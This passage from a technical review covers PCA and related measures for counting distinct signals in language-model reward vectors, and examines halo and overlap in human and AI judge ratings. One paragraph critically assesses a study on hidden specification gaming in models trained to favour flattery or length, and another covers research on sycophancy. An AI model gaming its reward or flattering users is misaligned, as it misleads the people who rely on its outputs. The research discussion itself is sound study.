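| 2 | 1.00 | 33% | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 2% | 0.71 | −0.67 | 0.23 |

The first component is roughly the average of helpfulness and correctness, and the second is mostly brevity. The third is close to the difference between helpfulness and correctness, which hardly varies because the two are nearly duplicates. The three rewards therefore carry only about two distinct signals. The signs of the loadings are arbitrary, since reversing every sign in a row gives an equally valid component.

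### Preparing the scores

An analyst looking for collapse should use the correlation matrix, because changing a dimension's units doesn't change its correlations with the others. With the covariance matrix, a difference in scale can look like collapse. Suppose five unrelated scores have equal variance and someone converts one of them from a 0–1 scale to a 0–100 scale. The first component of the covariance matrix then explains more than 99.9% of the variance, even though the scores are still unrelated.

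Dominance does depend on scale and on the training weights. To look for it, the analyst multiplies each column by its training weight and uses the covariance matrix. In the earlier example of *M3OPD-Reasoner*'s accuracy and format checks, both eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are 1, so there is no collapse. In the weighted covariance matrix, the first component is accuracy alone and accounts for almost 99% of the variance.

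The analyst also has to decide whether to subtract the mean of the whole dataset or the mean for each prompt in step 1. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so whatever those responses have in common drops out. *SALT* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives this for gradients, the directions in which each response would push the model's parameters. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so any part of the gradient that all the responses share cancels. Any part of the scores that they share cancels too. If the analyst subtracts only the dataset mean, differences between prompts stay in the table and can look like a collapse.

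Suppose an easy prompt and a hard prompt each have four responses, scored for helpfulness and safety, and the two scores are uncorrelated within each prompt. Every score is 7 or 9 on the easy prompt and 1 or 3 on the hard one. Across all eight responses, the correlation is 0.9 and the first principal component explains 95% of the variance. After centring the scores within each prompt, the correlation is 0 and each component explains half of the variance.

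Differences between prompts can also hide a real collapse. Suppose two responses to one prompt score (7, 5) and (5, 3) on helpfulness and safety, and two responses to another prompt score (5, 7) and (3, 5). The correlation between helpfulness and safety is 0 across the four responses but 1 within each prompt, so training receives only one signal.

One prompt is rarely enough for this analysis. After centring, a group of $G$ responses has at most $G-1$ components with nonzero variance, so four responses can show at most three dimensions. The analyst should therefore centre each prompt's scores separately and stack the rows from many prompts into one table. If the training method also divides each reward by its standard deviation within the group, as GDPO does, the analyst should do the same.

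### Turning eigenvalues into a count

The simplest summary is the share of variance that the first component explains, or the number of components needed to reach some share, such as 90%. Three other measures avoid the cut-off. With $p_k = \lambda_k / \sum_j \lambda_j$ as the share of component $k$, they are

$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\!\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right), \qquad \text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\lambda_1}.$$

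All three measures equal $K$ when $K$ components have the same variance and the rest have none. In the earlier example of complete collapse, where helpfulness duplicates correctness and safety duplicates politeness, the eigenvalues are 2, 2, 0 and 0, and every measure gives 2. The measures differ when the nonzero shares are unequal, because the effective rank gives small components more weight than the other two do, and the stable rank depends only on the largest share.

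If every pair of $K$ dimensions has the same correlation $\rho$, the first eigenvalue is $1 + (K-1)\rho$ and all the others are $1-\rho$. For five dimensions this gives:

| | Every pair correlated at 0.9 | Every pair correlated at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 4.6, then four of 0.1 | 2.2, then four of 0.7 |
| Share of the first component | 92% | 44% |
| Components needed for 90% | 1 | 5 |
| Stable rank | 1.09 | 2.27 |
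| Participation ratio | 1.18 | 3.68 |
| Effective rank | 1.48 | 4.32 |

Every measure gives close to one dimension at 0.9, but at 0.3 the results range from about two to five. Reporting that a reward vector has "four effective dimensions" therefore means little without stating the formula used.

The participation ratio of a correlation matrix has a simpler form. The squared eigenvalues add up to the same total as the squared entries of the matrix, so the ratio equals

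$$\frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\,\overline{\rho^2}},$$

where $\overline{\rho^2}$ is the average squared correlation between different dimensions. This makes it easy to see how modest correlations add up. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) measured eleven quality scores on 460,000 web texts and found that most of the correlations were below 0.5, which the paper takes as a sign that the scores capture distinct aspects. That is reasonable, and this is one of the better cases of named scores staying apart. But if all the correlations were exactly 0.5, the participation ratio would be only 3.1.

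None of these measures counts the signals that reach the policy. A weighted sum projects the reward vector onto a single direction, and component $k$ contributes $\lambda_k (w^\top v_k)^2$ to the sum's variance, where $w$ contains the weights on the standardised scores. If five dimensions have equal weights and the same positive correlation between every pair, the sum lies along the first component. At a correlation of 0.3, the other four components hold 56% of the vector's variance but contribute nothing to the sum.

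### What a large first component means

Whether a large first component is desirable depends on what the columns represent. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), each column contains the scores from one of seven language models, which all rate the same texts for the same quality. The first component explained 60% of the variance on average and 85% for sentiment. A large share is desirable here because it means the models agree.

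When the columns are supposed to measure different qualities, the same result suggests overlap. *WebNovelBench* (2025) has a judge score novels on eight dimensions of narrative quality. The first component explains over 75% of the variance, which doesn't support the paper's description of the dimensions as "complementary rather than redundant". With a first share of 75%, the participation ratio can't be higher than 1.75, however the remaining variance is divided.

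Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, tried to reduce such overlap. They scored emotional-support conversations on nine dimensions, and the first component explained 71% of the variance. Dropping the two most redundant dimensions lowered this to 67% and barely changed the ranking of the language models they compared. They then used another model to propose new dimensions and kept those that improved a combined measure of the rubric's quality. With the final eleven dimensions, the first component's share fell to 57%, which corresponds to a participation ratio between 2.0 and 2.9, or fewer than three effective dimensions.

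### Comparing the result with chance

PCA produces components even from random numbers. With 20 responses, the correlation between two unrelated scores has a standard deviation of about 0.23, and these chance correlations lower the participation ratio of five unrelated dimensions from 5 to about 4.1.

Parallel analysis checks for this. The analyst shuffles each column separately, which keeps the scores but removes any relation between columns, and then recalculates the eigenvalues. After several hundred repetitions, the analyst keeps a component only if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the corresponding eigenvalues from the shuffled tables. If the scores are centred by prompt, the shuffling should stay within each prompt. Some researchers use random normal numbers instead of shuffled scores; *Beyond Unidimensionality* uses 500 such artificial datasets. Shuffling seems better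 for rewards because it preserves the uneven distributions of pass-or-fail checks and five-point ratings.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) applies the method to eight scores that rate how feasible it would be to train AI on each of 10,045 work tasks with reinforcement learning. The first component has an eigenvalue of 5.52 and explains 69% of the variance. Unrelated scores in a sample that large would have eigenvalues very close to 1, so the first one isn't due to chance. Most of the scores load on the first component, but the score for access to tools loads almost entirely on the second, which explains 13%. The participation ratio is about 2.

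Parallel analysis counts components that several dimensions share, and this count is easy to misread as the number of signals. In a large sample, the five dimensions correlated at 0.9 give one surviving component. The five correlated at 0.3 also give one, because their other eigenvalues are all 0.7, below the value of about 1 that shuffled data would give. Five completely independent dimensions give none, so zero can be the best possible result for a developer who wants separate controls.

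### Reasons to distrust a count

Independent noise raises the apparent number of dimensions in a reward vector, so an unreliable judge can seem to measure more dimensions than a reliable one. Suppose five scorers all measure the same quality, and 30% of the variance in each score comes from that quality while the rest is independent error. Every pair of scores then correlates at 0.3, which gives the participation ratio of 3.68 from the table, although there is only one signal.

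Scoring the same responses twice can expose the problem. If each dimension's scores correlate at only 0.3 between the two scorings, then a correlation of 0.3 between dimensions is as high as it could be. Dividing the correlation between dimensions by the correlation between scorings gives 1, which is complete collapse. The second scoring should come from a different judge where possible. Huang and colleagues found that scores varied about 15 times as much between judges as between two runs of the same judge, so re-running one judge would have missed most of the disagreement.

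An analyst also has to work out what each component means from its loadings, which is impossible when several eigenvalues are equal. The four components with an eigenvalue of 0.1 in the table could be any four perpendicular directions within the same space. If eigenvalues are only close, the components can still rotate from one sample to another.

A first component may well reflect length, even though "overall quality" is the most obvious interpretation. In ArmoRM's data, most objectives correlated strongly with verbosity. An analyst can check for this by correlating the component's scores with the number of words in each response, then repeating the PCA after removing the part of each objective's score that length predicts.

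A component with a lot of variance also needn't reflect what people want. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) point out in *PReMISE*, a framework for auditing rubrics, that length may distinguish many pairs of responses even though the longer one wins only about half the time. One of their checks is effective dimensionality, and the source of rubrics with the highest value, 18, did not produce the rubrics that best predicted human preferences. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) similarly finds that the number of dimensions in judges' scores hardly predicts how well the judges agree with people (correlation 0.12). It matters more whether the judges' scores vary in the same directions as human ratings.

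Components that explain little variance can still be important. When Huang and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with its successor GPT-5, the score for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44 points on a ten-point scale, while the average of all nine dimensions fell by only 0.32. Anyone who kept only the first component because it explained 71% of the variance could easily have missed the larger drop.

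### Outputs and internal representations

Many papers that report a low-dimensional reward or preference apply PCA to something other than reward scores. In a reward model such as ArmoRM, each reward is a weighted sum of the model's internal features. If $\phi$ is the vector of features, $\Sigma_\phi$ its covariance matrix and $W$ the matrix of weights, the rewards are $W\phi$ and their covariance matrix is $W \Sigma_\phi W^\top$. The number of dimensions in the features therefore doesn't determine how many the rewards have.

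Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 99 and 1, and the helpfulness score equals the first feature while the safety score equals the second. The first principal component of the features explains 99% of their variance, but the two scores are uncorrelated. If both scores instead used the same feature weights, they would collapse onto one dimension no matter how varied the features were.

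The typical values also differ. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, found participation ratios of 98 to 107 in the early layers of five small language models that trained successfully, and 30 to 46 in three that didn't. The participation ratio of a vector of five rewards can't exceed 5. Tang and Yang (2025), in *SR-GRPO*, compute the stable rank of a table with a row for each token of a single response, and use it as a reward. With the model Qwen3-8B, the response with the higher stable rank was the preferred one in 84% of pairs on RewardBench, a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses. The dimensions here are directions in which a response's tokens differ, and they are unrelated to named qualities.

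### Looking for dimensions in preference data

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, use PCA to build several rewards from data that contain no named scores. They started with 550,000 pairs of responses in which a person or a model had chosen one over the other. They subtracted the features of the rejected response from those of the chosen one in each pair, then ran PCA on all the differences. Each component became a reward, or "head", of their Decomposed Reward Model. Subtracting within a pair has the same effect as centring within a prompt, so differences between prompts don't distort the components.

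Different heads did best on different qualities when they used features from a reward model based on Gemma-2B. One head reached 96% accuracy on preferences about humour, compared with 69% for a single reward trained on the same data. Luo and colleagues picked the best of 100 heads using the test examples, which inflates the figure. But with 80 examples, the best of 100 random guessers would reach only about 64%, so selection alone can't explain the 96%.

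To adapt to a particular quality, they weighted 100 heads according to how well each one predicted a few labelled examples. They used five examples per quality on a test called RPR and 15 on RewardBench. For comparison, they did the same with heads that pointed in random directions:

| Source of features | Test | Single trained reward | Random heads (better version) | PCA heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
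| Gemma-2B reward model | RPR | 0.714 | 0.848 | 0.900 |
| Gemma-2B reward model | RewardBench | 0.733 | 0.787 | 0.814 |
| Llama-3-8B reward model | RPR | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.931 |
| Llama-3-8B reward model | RewardBench | 0.871 | 0.868 | 0.885 |
| Gemma-2-9B chat model | RPR | 0.746 | 0.630 | 0.796 |
| Gemma-2-9B chat model | RewardBench | 0.759 | 0.770 | 0.830 |

PCA heads perform best in every row, so the directions are useful. But for Gemma-2B, random heads achieve about 70% of the PCA heads' improvement over the single reward, which suggests that much of the benefit for that model comes from having many heads and a few labelled examples.

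The theoretical argument for PCA is weaker than these results. Luo and colleagues argue that when differences between responses are small, the best preference direction is approximately an eigenvector of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. They assume that the differences $z$ average to zero. In that case the usual training objective for a direction $w$ of length 1 is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma(w^\top z)\right] \approx -\ln 2 - \tfrac{1}{8}\, w^\top \Sigma w,$$

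where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This is highest in the direction with the *least* variance, which is the last component. PCA also makes almost no use of people's choices. Swapping "chosen" and "rejected" turns $z$ into $-z$, and $zz^\top$ stays the same. The first head probably did well overall because two of the three feature sources were already reward models, with a strong direction for general quality.

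*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) starts with named preferences, whereas Luo and colleagues didn't examine what each of the 2,048 or 4,096 heads represents. Vodrahalli and colleagues selected 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between the answers of two models, and asked GPT-4o to list preferences that could explain each choice. This produced 4,469 distinct descriptions, which GPT-4o grouped into 230 categories. They kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of comparisons, which together covered more than 89% of the descriptions. The most common were clarity (48% of comparisons), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%).

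They then showed 50 people some of the comparisons, along with the winning response, and asked why it had won. Participants chose "other reason(s)" only about 8% of the time. This supports the claim that the categories cover most of the reasons people would give, though a reason that sounds plausible afterwards may not be the original rater's.

Vodrahalli and colleagues call the 21 categories a low-rank basis, but they counted how often each category occurs and didn't measure whether the categories vary independently. Most comparisons had two preferences attached, so clarity and thoroughness could overlap heavily and still count as two categories. A reward vector with one component for each category could therefore have far fewer than 21 independent dimensions. The total of 21 also depends on the 1% cut-off.

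### Curved sets and nearest neighbours

PCA finds straight directions, so it can overcount dimensions when scores follow a curve. Suppose a response's length alone determines two rewards. Thoroughness rises steadily with length, while readability is highest at a medium length and falls off equally on both sides. If lengths are spread evenly around the medium, the rewards are uncorrelated, and PCA counts two full dimensions instead of one.

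Manifold methods estimate how many numbers are needed to locate a point on such a curve or surface, which is called its intrinsic dimension. One approach measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If we double the radius around a point, the number of neighbours doubles on a curve, quadruples on a surface, and grows by a factor of $2^d$ in $d$ dimensions. A popular estimator uses only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, because the average of $\ln(r_2/r_1)$ is approximately $1/d$. Another approach, local PCA, applies ordinary PCA to small neighbourhoods, where a smooth curve is almost straight.

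Comparing geodesic distance with straight-line distance shows how strongly the set bends. To estimate geodesic distance, the analyst links each point to its nearest neighbours and measures the shortest path through these links. Opposite points on a circle of radius 1 are 2 apart in a straight line but about 3.14 apart along the circle. A ratio close to 1 between the two distances suggests that the set is nearly flat.

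For a reward vector, the PCA count can still be useful alongside the intrinsic dimension. In the example of thoroughness and readability, raising the weight on readability moves the best response toward a medium length, so both weights have an effect, but only on length. PCA is the better guide to whether changing the weights will affect the ranking, and the intrinsic dimension better indicates how many properties of the response the rewards measure.

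Nearest-neighbour methods also suit continuous measurements better than typical rewards. Five ratings from 0 to 4 allow only 3,125 different vectors, and five pass-or-fail checks allow 32. In a large dataset, most responses would have the same vector as another response, so the distance between them would be zero and the logarithm above would be undefined.

*Mechanistic Origins of Specification Gaming*, an anonymous conference submission, describes three versions of a Qwen-3 model, one trained on ordinary preference data, one on data that favoured long responses, and one on data that favoured flattery. At the sixth layer, the first principal component explained essentially all of the variance in the model's activations. Local PCA found about 4.6 dimensions there, down from about 15 in earlier layers, and the estimate of intrinsic dimension was about 9, down from 25. These measures probably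 disagree because a long, thin cloud of points has nearly all its variance in one direction, even though neighbouring points still differ in several others.

The study is weak evidence about reward gaming. The three versions behaved almost identically, with average flattery scores of 0.408, 0.409 and 0.407 and responses of similar length. The paper interprets this as gaming that outside tests can't detect. A simpler explanation is that the training failed to produce any gaming, and that the geometry reflects ordinary differences between fine-tuned models. The paper also reports two geodesic results that can't both be true of the same network of links: no path connects the ordinary version's activations to those of the other two, yet half of the path between those two runs through the region the ordinary version's activations occupy.

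Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, studied repetition and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, in 23 models. They call their method manifold analysis, but it consists of selecting neurons whose activity predicts the behaviour and running ordinary PCA on them. The averages show how much a cut-off can matter:

| Behaviour | Neurons selected | First component | First three components | Components needed for 90% |
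|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 37 | 53% | 80% | 17 |
| Sycophancy | 66 | 47% | 73% | 9 |

Repetition appears to have fewer dimensions than sycophancy if we go by how much variance the first three components explain, but more if we count the components needed to explain 90% of it. Both studies measured activations in the model that writes the responses. Neither estimated the intrinsic dimension of a vector of named rewards, so we have so far learned very little from manifold methods about whether such vectors collapse.

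### When a few dimensions are enough

Even accurate scores can produce a low count, because they correlate when weak responses are bad at everything. Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, conjectures that human values occupy only a few of the high-variance directions inside a language model. One suggested reason is that distinctions such as toxic versus harmless come up constantly in training text, whereas subtle ethical distinctions are rare. Young presents the conjecture as an open question, without proof.

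Fewer dimensions can also make training easier. Most algorithms for reinforcement learning with several objectives handle between two and four. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park and Sung, 2025) presents a method that compresses larger reward vectors during training while preserving Pareto-optimality (no alternative improves one objective without harming another). The method beat other ways of compressing rewards during training, including in an environment with sixteen objectives. Ordinary PCA doesn't guarantee Pareto-optimality, because it keeps the directions in which rewards vary most.

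*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) makes a more mathematical case for a moderately sized embedding, the list of features from which a reward model computes a single score. Because people disagree, their pooled preferences can form a cycle. Suppose two thirds of comparisons favour response A over B, two thirds favour B over C, and two thirds favour C over A. No single score can reproduce these preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

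Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's excess loss, its shortfall from perfect predictions, can be split into two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same. The agreement cost comes from preferences that no single score can fit, such as a cycle. A larger embedding reduces the embedding loss by distinguishing more responses, but it can also reveal more cycles. They also prove that lower bounds on the two parts move in opposite directions as the embedding grows, and conclude that an intermediate size can be better than either extreme. In their experiments with synthetic data, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgments of chatbot conversations, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate size.

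For the cycle, using a smaller embedding changes the type of excess loss but not the amount. An embedding that can't distinguish A from C hides the cycle, so all of the excess loss is embedding loss. With an embedding that distinguishes all three responses, all of it is agreement cost. In both cases, the best available score predicts 50% for every comparison, and the excess loss is about 0.057 per comparison.

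The theorem assumes that a larger embedding keeps all the distinctions of a smaller one, so any score computable from the smaller embedding is also computable from the larger. The lowest achievable loss on the same data therefore can't rise as the embedding grows. If a moderate size performs best, the cause must be something else, such as imperfect fitting or the theorem's restrictions on which scores are allowed. Those are practical reasons to prefer a moderate embedding, but they don't show that extra dimensions are harmful in themselves. The theorem also concerns the features behind a single score, so it doesn't show how many named rewards a developer should use.

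## What human and AI ratings show about overlapping dimensions

Reward models learn from ratings, and some training runs use an AI judge's ratings directly as rewards. Researchers have found high correlations between supposedly separate qualities in both human and AI ratings. A high correlation can come from the responses, the raters or the data collection method, and each cause needs a different remedy.

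### Two sets of human ratings

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) published *HelpSteer*, a dataset of 37,120 responses that contractors rated from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. HelpSteer2 used the same five attributes a year later. The table shows how strongly each attribute correlates with helpfulness and how widely its scores vary.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 | Standard deviation, HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
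|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.27 |
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.27 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.76 |

In HelpSteer, correctness correlates with helpfulness at 0.8525, so it alone accounts for 72.7% of the variance in helpfulness. Adding the other three attributes raises this only to 73.0%, though Wang and colleagues present the four together as a comprehensive account of what makes a response helpful. Coherence, for example, correlates with helpfulness at 0.63 but barely improves a prediction that already uses correctness.

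Several things changed between the two datasets:

- One model with 43 billion parameters wrote all the HelpSteer responses, four to a prompt. HelpSteer2 has two responses per prompt, always from different sources, which include models of several sizes and human writers.
- HelpSteer's prompts often contained long reference texts to summarise or rewrite. Most of HelpSteer2's came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared.
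- One annotator rated each HelpSteer response. At least three rated each HelpSteer2 response, and they scored the two answers to a prompt one after the other.
- For HelpSteer2, the vendor and the researchers discarded about half of all annotations, including those from people who often disagreed with the others.

Wang and colleagues attribute the lower correlation for coherence in HelpSteer2 to better models, whose responses were nearly all coherent (the average score was 3.64 out of 4). The ratings support this, since an extra point of coherence went with more extra helpfulness in HelpSteer2 (0.97 points) than in HelpSteer (0.81 points). The correlation fell because coherence varied less and helpfulness varied more for reasons other than coherence.

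The spread of correctness ratings grew by 28%. That would have raised the correlation between correctness and helpfulness from 0.85 to about 0.90 if nothing else about their relationship had changed. More careful rating may account for the rest of the increase. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that facts matter more once almost every response is coherent. Both explanations are possible, but too much changed at once to tell which is right.

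They welcome the drop in verbosity's correlation with helpfulness as a sign that long answers swayed annotators less. But the HelpSteer2 responses were also three times as long on average, which could explain some of the drop, because extra detail probably improves a short answer more than an already detailed one. A correlation of 0.06 also doesn't prove that length is irrelevant, since helpfulness may peak at a medium length.

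### Why two ratings might correlate

Helpfulness and correctness ratings may overlap because helpful responses are in fact correct. HelpSteer2's instructions also make some overlap unavoidable, because they define helpfulness as an "overall quality rating" and count completeness as part of correctness. An answer that leaves out something important should lose points on both.

The instructions still allow scores for correctness and helpfulness to differ. In one example, the question is whether a paragraph contains religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets 4 for both attributes, while a full sentence with the same meaning gets 4 for correctness but 3 for helpfulness. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, notes that some criteria are prerequisites for others. For example, a response can't correctly explain why its answer is right if the answer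 is wrong.

Correlated scores could also come from a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences scores that are meant to be separate. An annotator who enjoys a fluent answer might rate it highly for correctness without checking the facts. The ratings for fluency and correctness would then be correlated even if the two qualities were unrelated in the responses.

The qualities may also vary together in the responses themselves. If a strong model wrote half of the responses and a weak model wrote the other half, few useful answers would contain a serious factual error and few accurate answers would miss the point, so even perfect raters would produce a high correlation. Pooling easy and hard prompts can have the same effect, and both HelpSteer papers calculate their correlations across all prompts.

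If the overlap is real, the ratings are accurate and the developer may need fewer dimensions. If it comes from a halo effect, the developer needs a better rating procedure. If the right responses are missing, someone has to write or find them.

### How noise changes a correlation

Random error lowers correlations, as in the earlier example of five noisy scorers, and a formula can correct for this. A score's reliability is the share of its variance that isn't random error. If the errors in two scores are independent, then

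$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}},$$

where $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the two reliabilities. Psychologists call the effect attenuation.

We can apply the formula to coherence and helpfulness in HelpSteer2. Agreement between annotators, measured by a weighted kappa that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.428 for coherence and 0.791 for helpfulness. Kappa $\kappa$ is a reasonable stand-in for the reliability of one rating. If each final score averages three ratings, its reliability rises to $3\kappa/(1+2\kappa)$, which gives 0.692 and 0.919. The corrected correlation is

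$$\frac{0.498}{\sqrt{0.692 \times 0.919}} = 0.62.$$

So the two qualities overlap somewhat more than the published 0.50 suggests.

For helpfulness and correctness, the same calculation gives 0.943/0.920 = 1.03, but a correlation can't exceed 1. The excess is small and kappa is only an approximation, but the likely reason is that the errors aren't independent. Each annotator gave both scores, so someone who misjudged one probably misjudged the other too.

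The original HelpSteer gives a stronger hint of this. In the first round of HelpSteer2 ratings, before the researchers and their vendor clarified the guidelines, agreement between annotators was only about 0.47 on both attributes. If HelpSteer's single ratings were no more reliable than that, independent errors would have capped the correlation between the attributes at about 0.47, but it was 0.85. Halo would produce shared errors, but so would an annotator who is lenient about everything, or who overlooks a false claim and honestly rates the response too high on both attributes.

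AI ratings are noisy too. *RoPoLL* (2026), a paper on combining AI judges, compared 13 judges and found that the average correlation between two judges scoring the same attribute was 0.49 on HelpSteer2 and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. If each judge's scores have a reliability of 0.49 and the judges' errors are independent, one judge's helpfulness scores couldn't correlate above 0.49 with another's correctness scores, even if the two dimensions had collapsed into one.

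Agreement between AI judges can also overstate their reliability, because they make many of the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three language models and a specialised classifier on HelpSteer2 responses. The average weighted kappa was 0.66 between judges but only 0.31 between the judges and the human ratings. A developer who used 0.66 as the reliability would treat shared mistakes as signal and correct too little for the judges' unreliability.

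### Factor collapse in AI judges

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares models' answers to 500 difficult prompts with a baseline model's. They gave four judges five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. In a single reply, each judge had to compare the two answers on each criterion, consider how much each criterion should count for that prompt, and give an overall verdict. Every comparison used a five-step scale.

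Averaged over the four judges, the rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. Feuer and colleagues call this factor collapse and conclude that the judges can't meaningfully distinguish the criteria in this setting.

The choice of models could also explain the overlap. The twelve models in this set ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. A weak model like OPT-125M would lose on almost everything, even if a judge kept the criteria carefully apart. The instructions also created some overlap by stating that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness.

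Feuer and colleagues also tested how well the five criterion scores predict the overall verdict. They fitted a regression with a fixed weight for each criterion, then a more flexible one with squares and products of the scores. The table shows the share of the verdict's variance that the better regression left unexplained.

| Judge | Unexplained share of the verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
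| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

They use the unexplained share to measure how far a judge departs from its own rubric. A judge that followed its instructions would also leave some variance unexplained, since it was supposed to change the weights from prompt to prompt. But changing the weights can't account for much of the unexplained share if the criteria are near-duplicates, because any set of positive weights then gives almost the same total.

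The two results are therefore hard to reconcile if both describe single comparisons. If a halo effect from the overall verdict had produced the high correlations, the criterion scores should have predicted that verdict well. The 0.93 probably describes models' average scores over many prompts. Averaging removes most of the noise in single judgments and leaves each model's general quality. If so, the correlations are weak evidence about how a judge scores one response, which is what matters for a reward vector.

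Some of the unexplained variance may come from missing scores. In the settings without reasoning, the software couldn't extract a score from 13 to 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's judgments and recorded ties instead. All four judges are old models, so these percentages may not apply to current ones.

Feuer and colleagues then had judges score correctness, conciseness and style in isolation. The scores changed a lot, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same, so they conclude that scoring everything at once didn't cause the failures. This is reasonable evidence about the rankings, but a dozen very unequal models could keep the same ranking even with a lot of halo in the individual scores.

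### Separating halo from real overlap

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo more directly, using 12 AI judges and 2,377 school essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which scores five competencies separately. The other 1,400 were English essays from ASAP, a public collection. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. The study mainly examined how harshly the judges marked and whether this changed with the wording or the model version, but one hypothesis concerned halo.

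On the ENEM essays, the average correlation between competencies was 0.64 in the human scores and ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across the AI judges. Sunkavalli doesn't count these raw correlations as evidence of halo, because good writers tend to do well on every competency. The study uses a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. The residual is the actual score minus the prediction.

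A residual is positive when a judge scores an essay higher on a competency than the model predicts. Residual halo is the average correlation between a judge's residuals for different competencies, so it is high when a judge who scores an essay above the prediction on one of the five competencies tends to do the same on the others. It averaged 0.26 across the 12 judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

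A simple example shows why raw and residual correlations can differ so much. Suppose each score is the sum of three independent parts: the essay's overall quality (variance 5), the judge's personal impression of the essay (variance 1), and random error (variance 4). Any two competencies share the first two parts, so their raw correlation is (5 + 1)/10 = 0.6. Subtracting overall quality leaves only the impression and the error, so the residual correlation is 1/5 = 0.2. If the judge had no halo, meaning no personal impression that affected every score, the raw correlation would fall only slightly, to 5/9 = 0.56, while the residual correlation would fall to 0.

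Real residuals isolate halo less cleanly, because the model has to estimate overall quality from the scores themselves. If every judge is too generous to polished prose, the estimate includes that shared generosity, so that kind of halo is removed along with quality. If grammar and vocabulary really are more closely related than the other competencies, their extra overlap stays in the residuals and can be mistaken for halo.

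Sunkavalli first compared the judges' halo on the ENEM essays with that of trained human raters on two sets of ASAP essays. The judges' average was higher by slightly more than the margin of 0.10 fixed in advance. But the essays, languages and criteria all differed, so Sunkavalli had 11 of the judges score the same ASAP essays on the same traits as the people, and calculated everyone's residuals together:

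| Essays | Residual halo of AI judges | Residual halo of the two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.07–0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| ASAP set 8 | 0.27–0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No AI judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone person on either set. Sunkavalli concludes that there is no credible evidence that AI judges show more halo than trained people, and considers the question unresolved.

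That caution seems right, and the comparison may even overstate the human raters' halo. When Sunkavalli analysed the human raters without the judges, their residual halo was only 0.00 to 0.26. With two raters, the estimate of an essay's quality is largely the average of their own impressions, so subtracting it removes much of their halo. With 11 judges added, the estimate mostly follows the judges, so if a person likes an essay more than the judges do, the difference counts as that person's halo. This would explain why the human values rose so much, though the study doesn't test it.

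### Scoring one criterion at a time

In a smaller test, which Sunkavalli added after registering the study, six of the cheaper judges scored 125 ENEM essays again with a separate call for each competency. Residual halo fell for five of the six judges, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Because the judges and essays were the same in both conditions, this is the best evidence here that the rating procedure creates some of the overlap.

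Part of the drop could still be noise. Separate calls may produce independent random errors, which would lower the correlation between residuals without making the judge better at telling the competencies apart. Repeating the separate calls would show whether they are less reliable.

Less halo also doesn't guarantee more accurate scores. Rao and Callison-Burch had three language models judge 5,003 combinations of a text and a criterion, drawn from seven benchmarks with human labels. Each model worked once with a single criterion per request and once with the whole rubric. Splitting the benchmarks into nine groups gave 27 comparisons of accuracy:

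- In 16 comparisons the two methods were within five percentage points of each other, and 7 were inconclusive.
- Reading the whole rubric was better for two models on essays by English learners, by 5.9 and 6.1 points.
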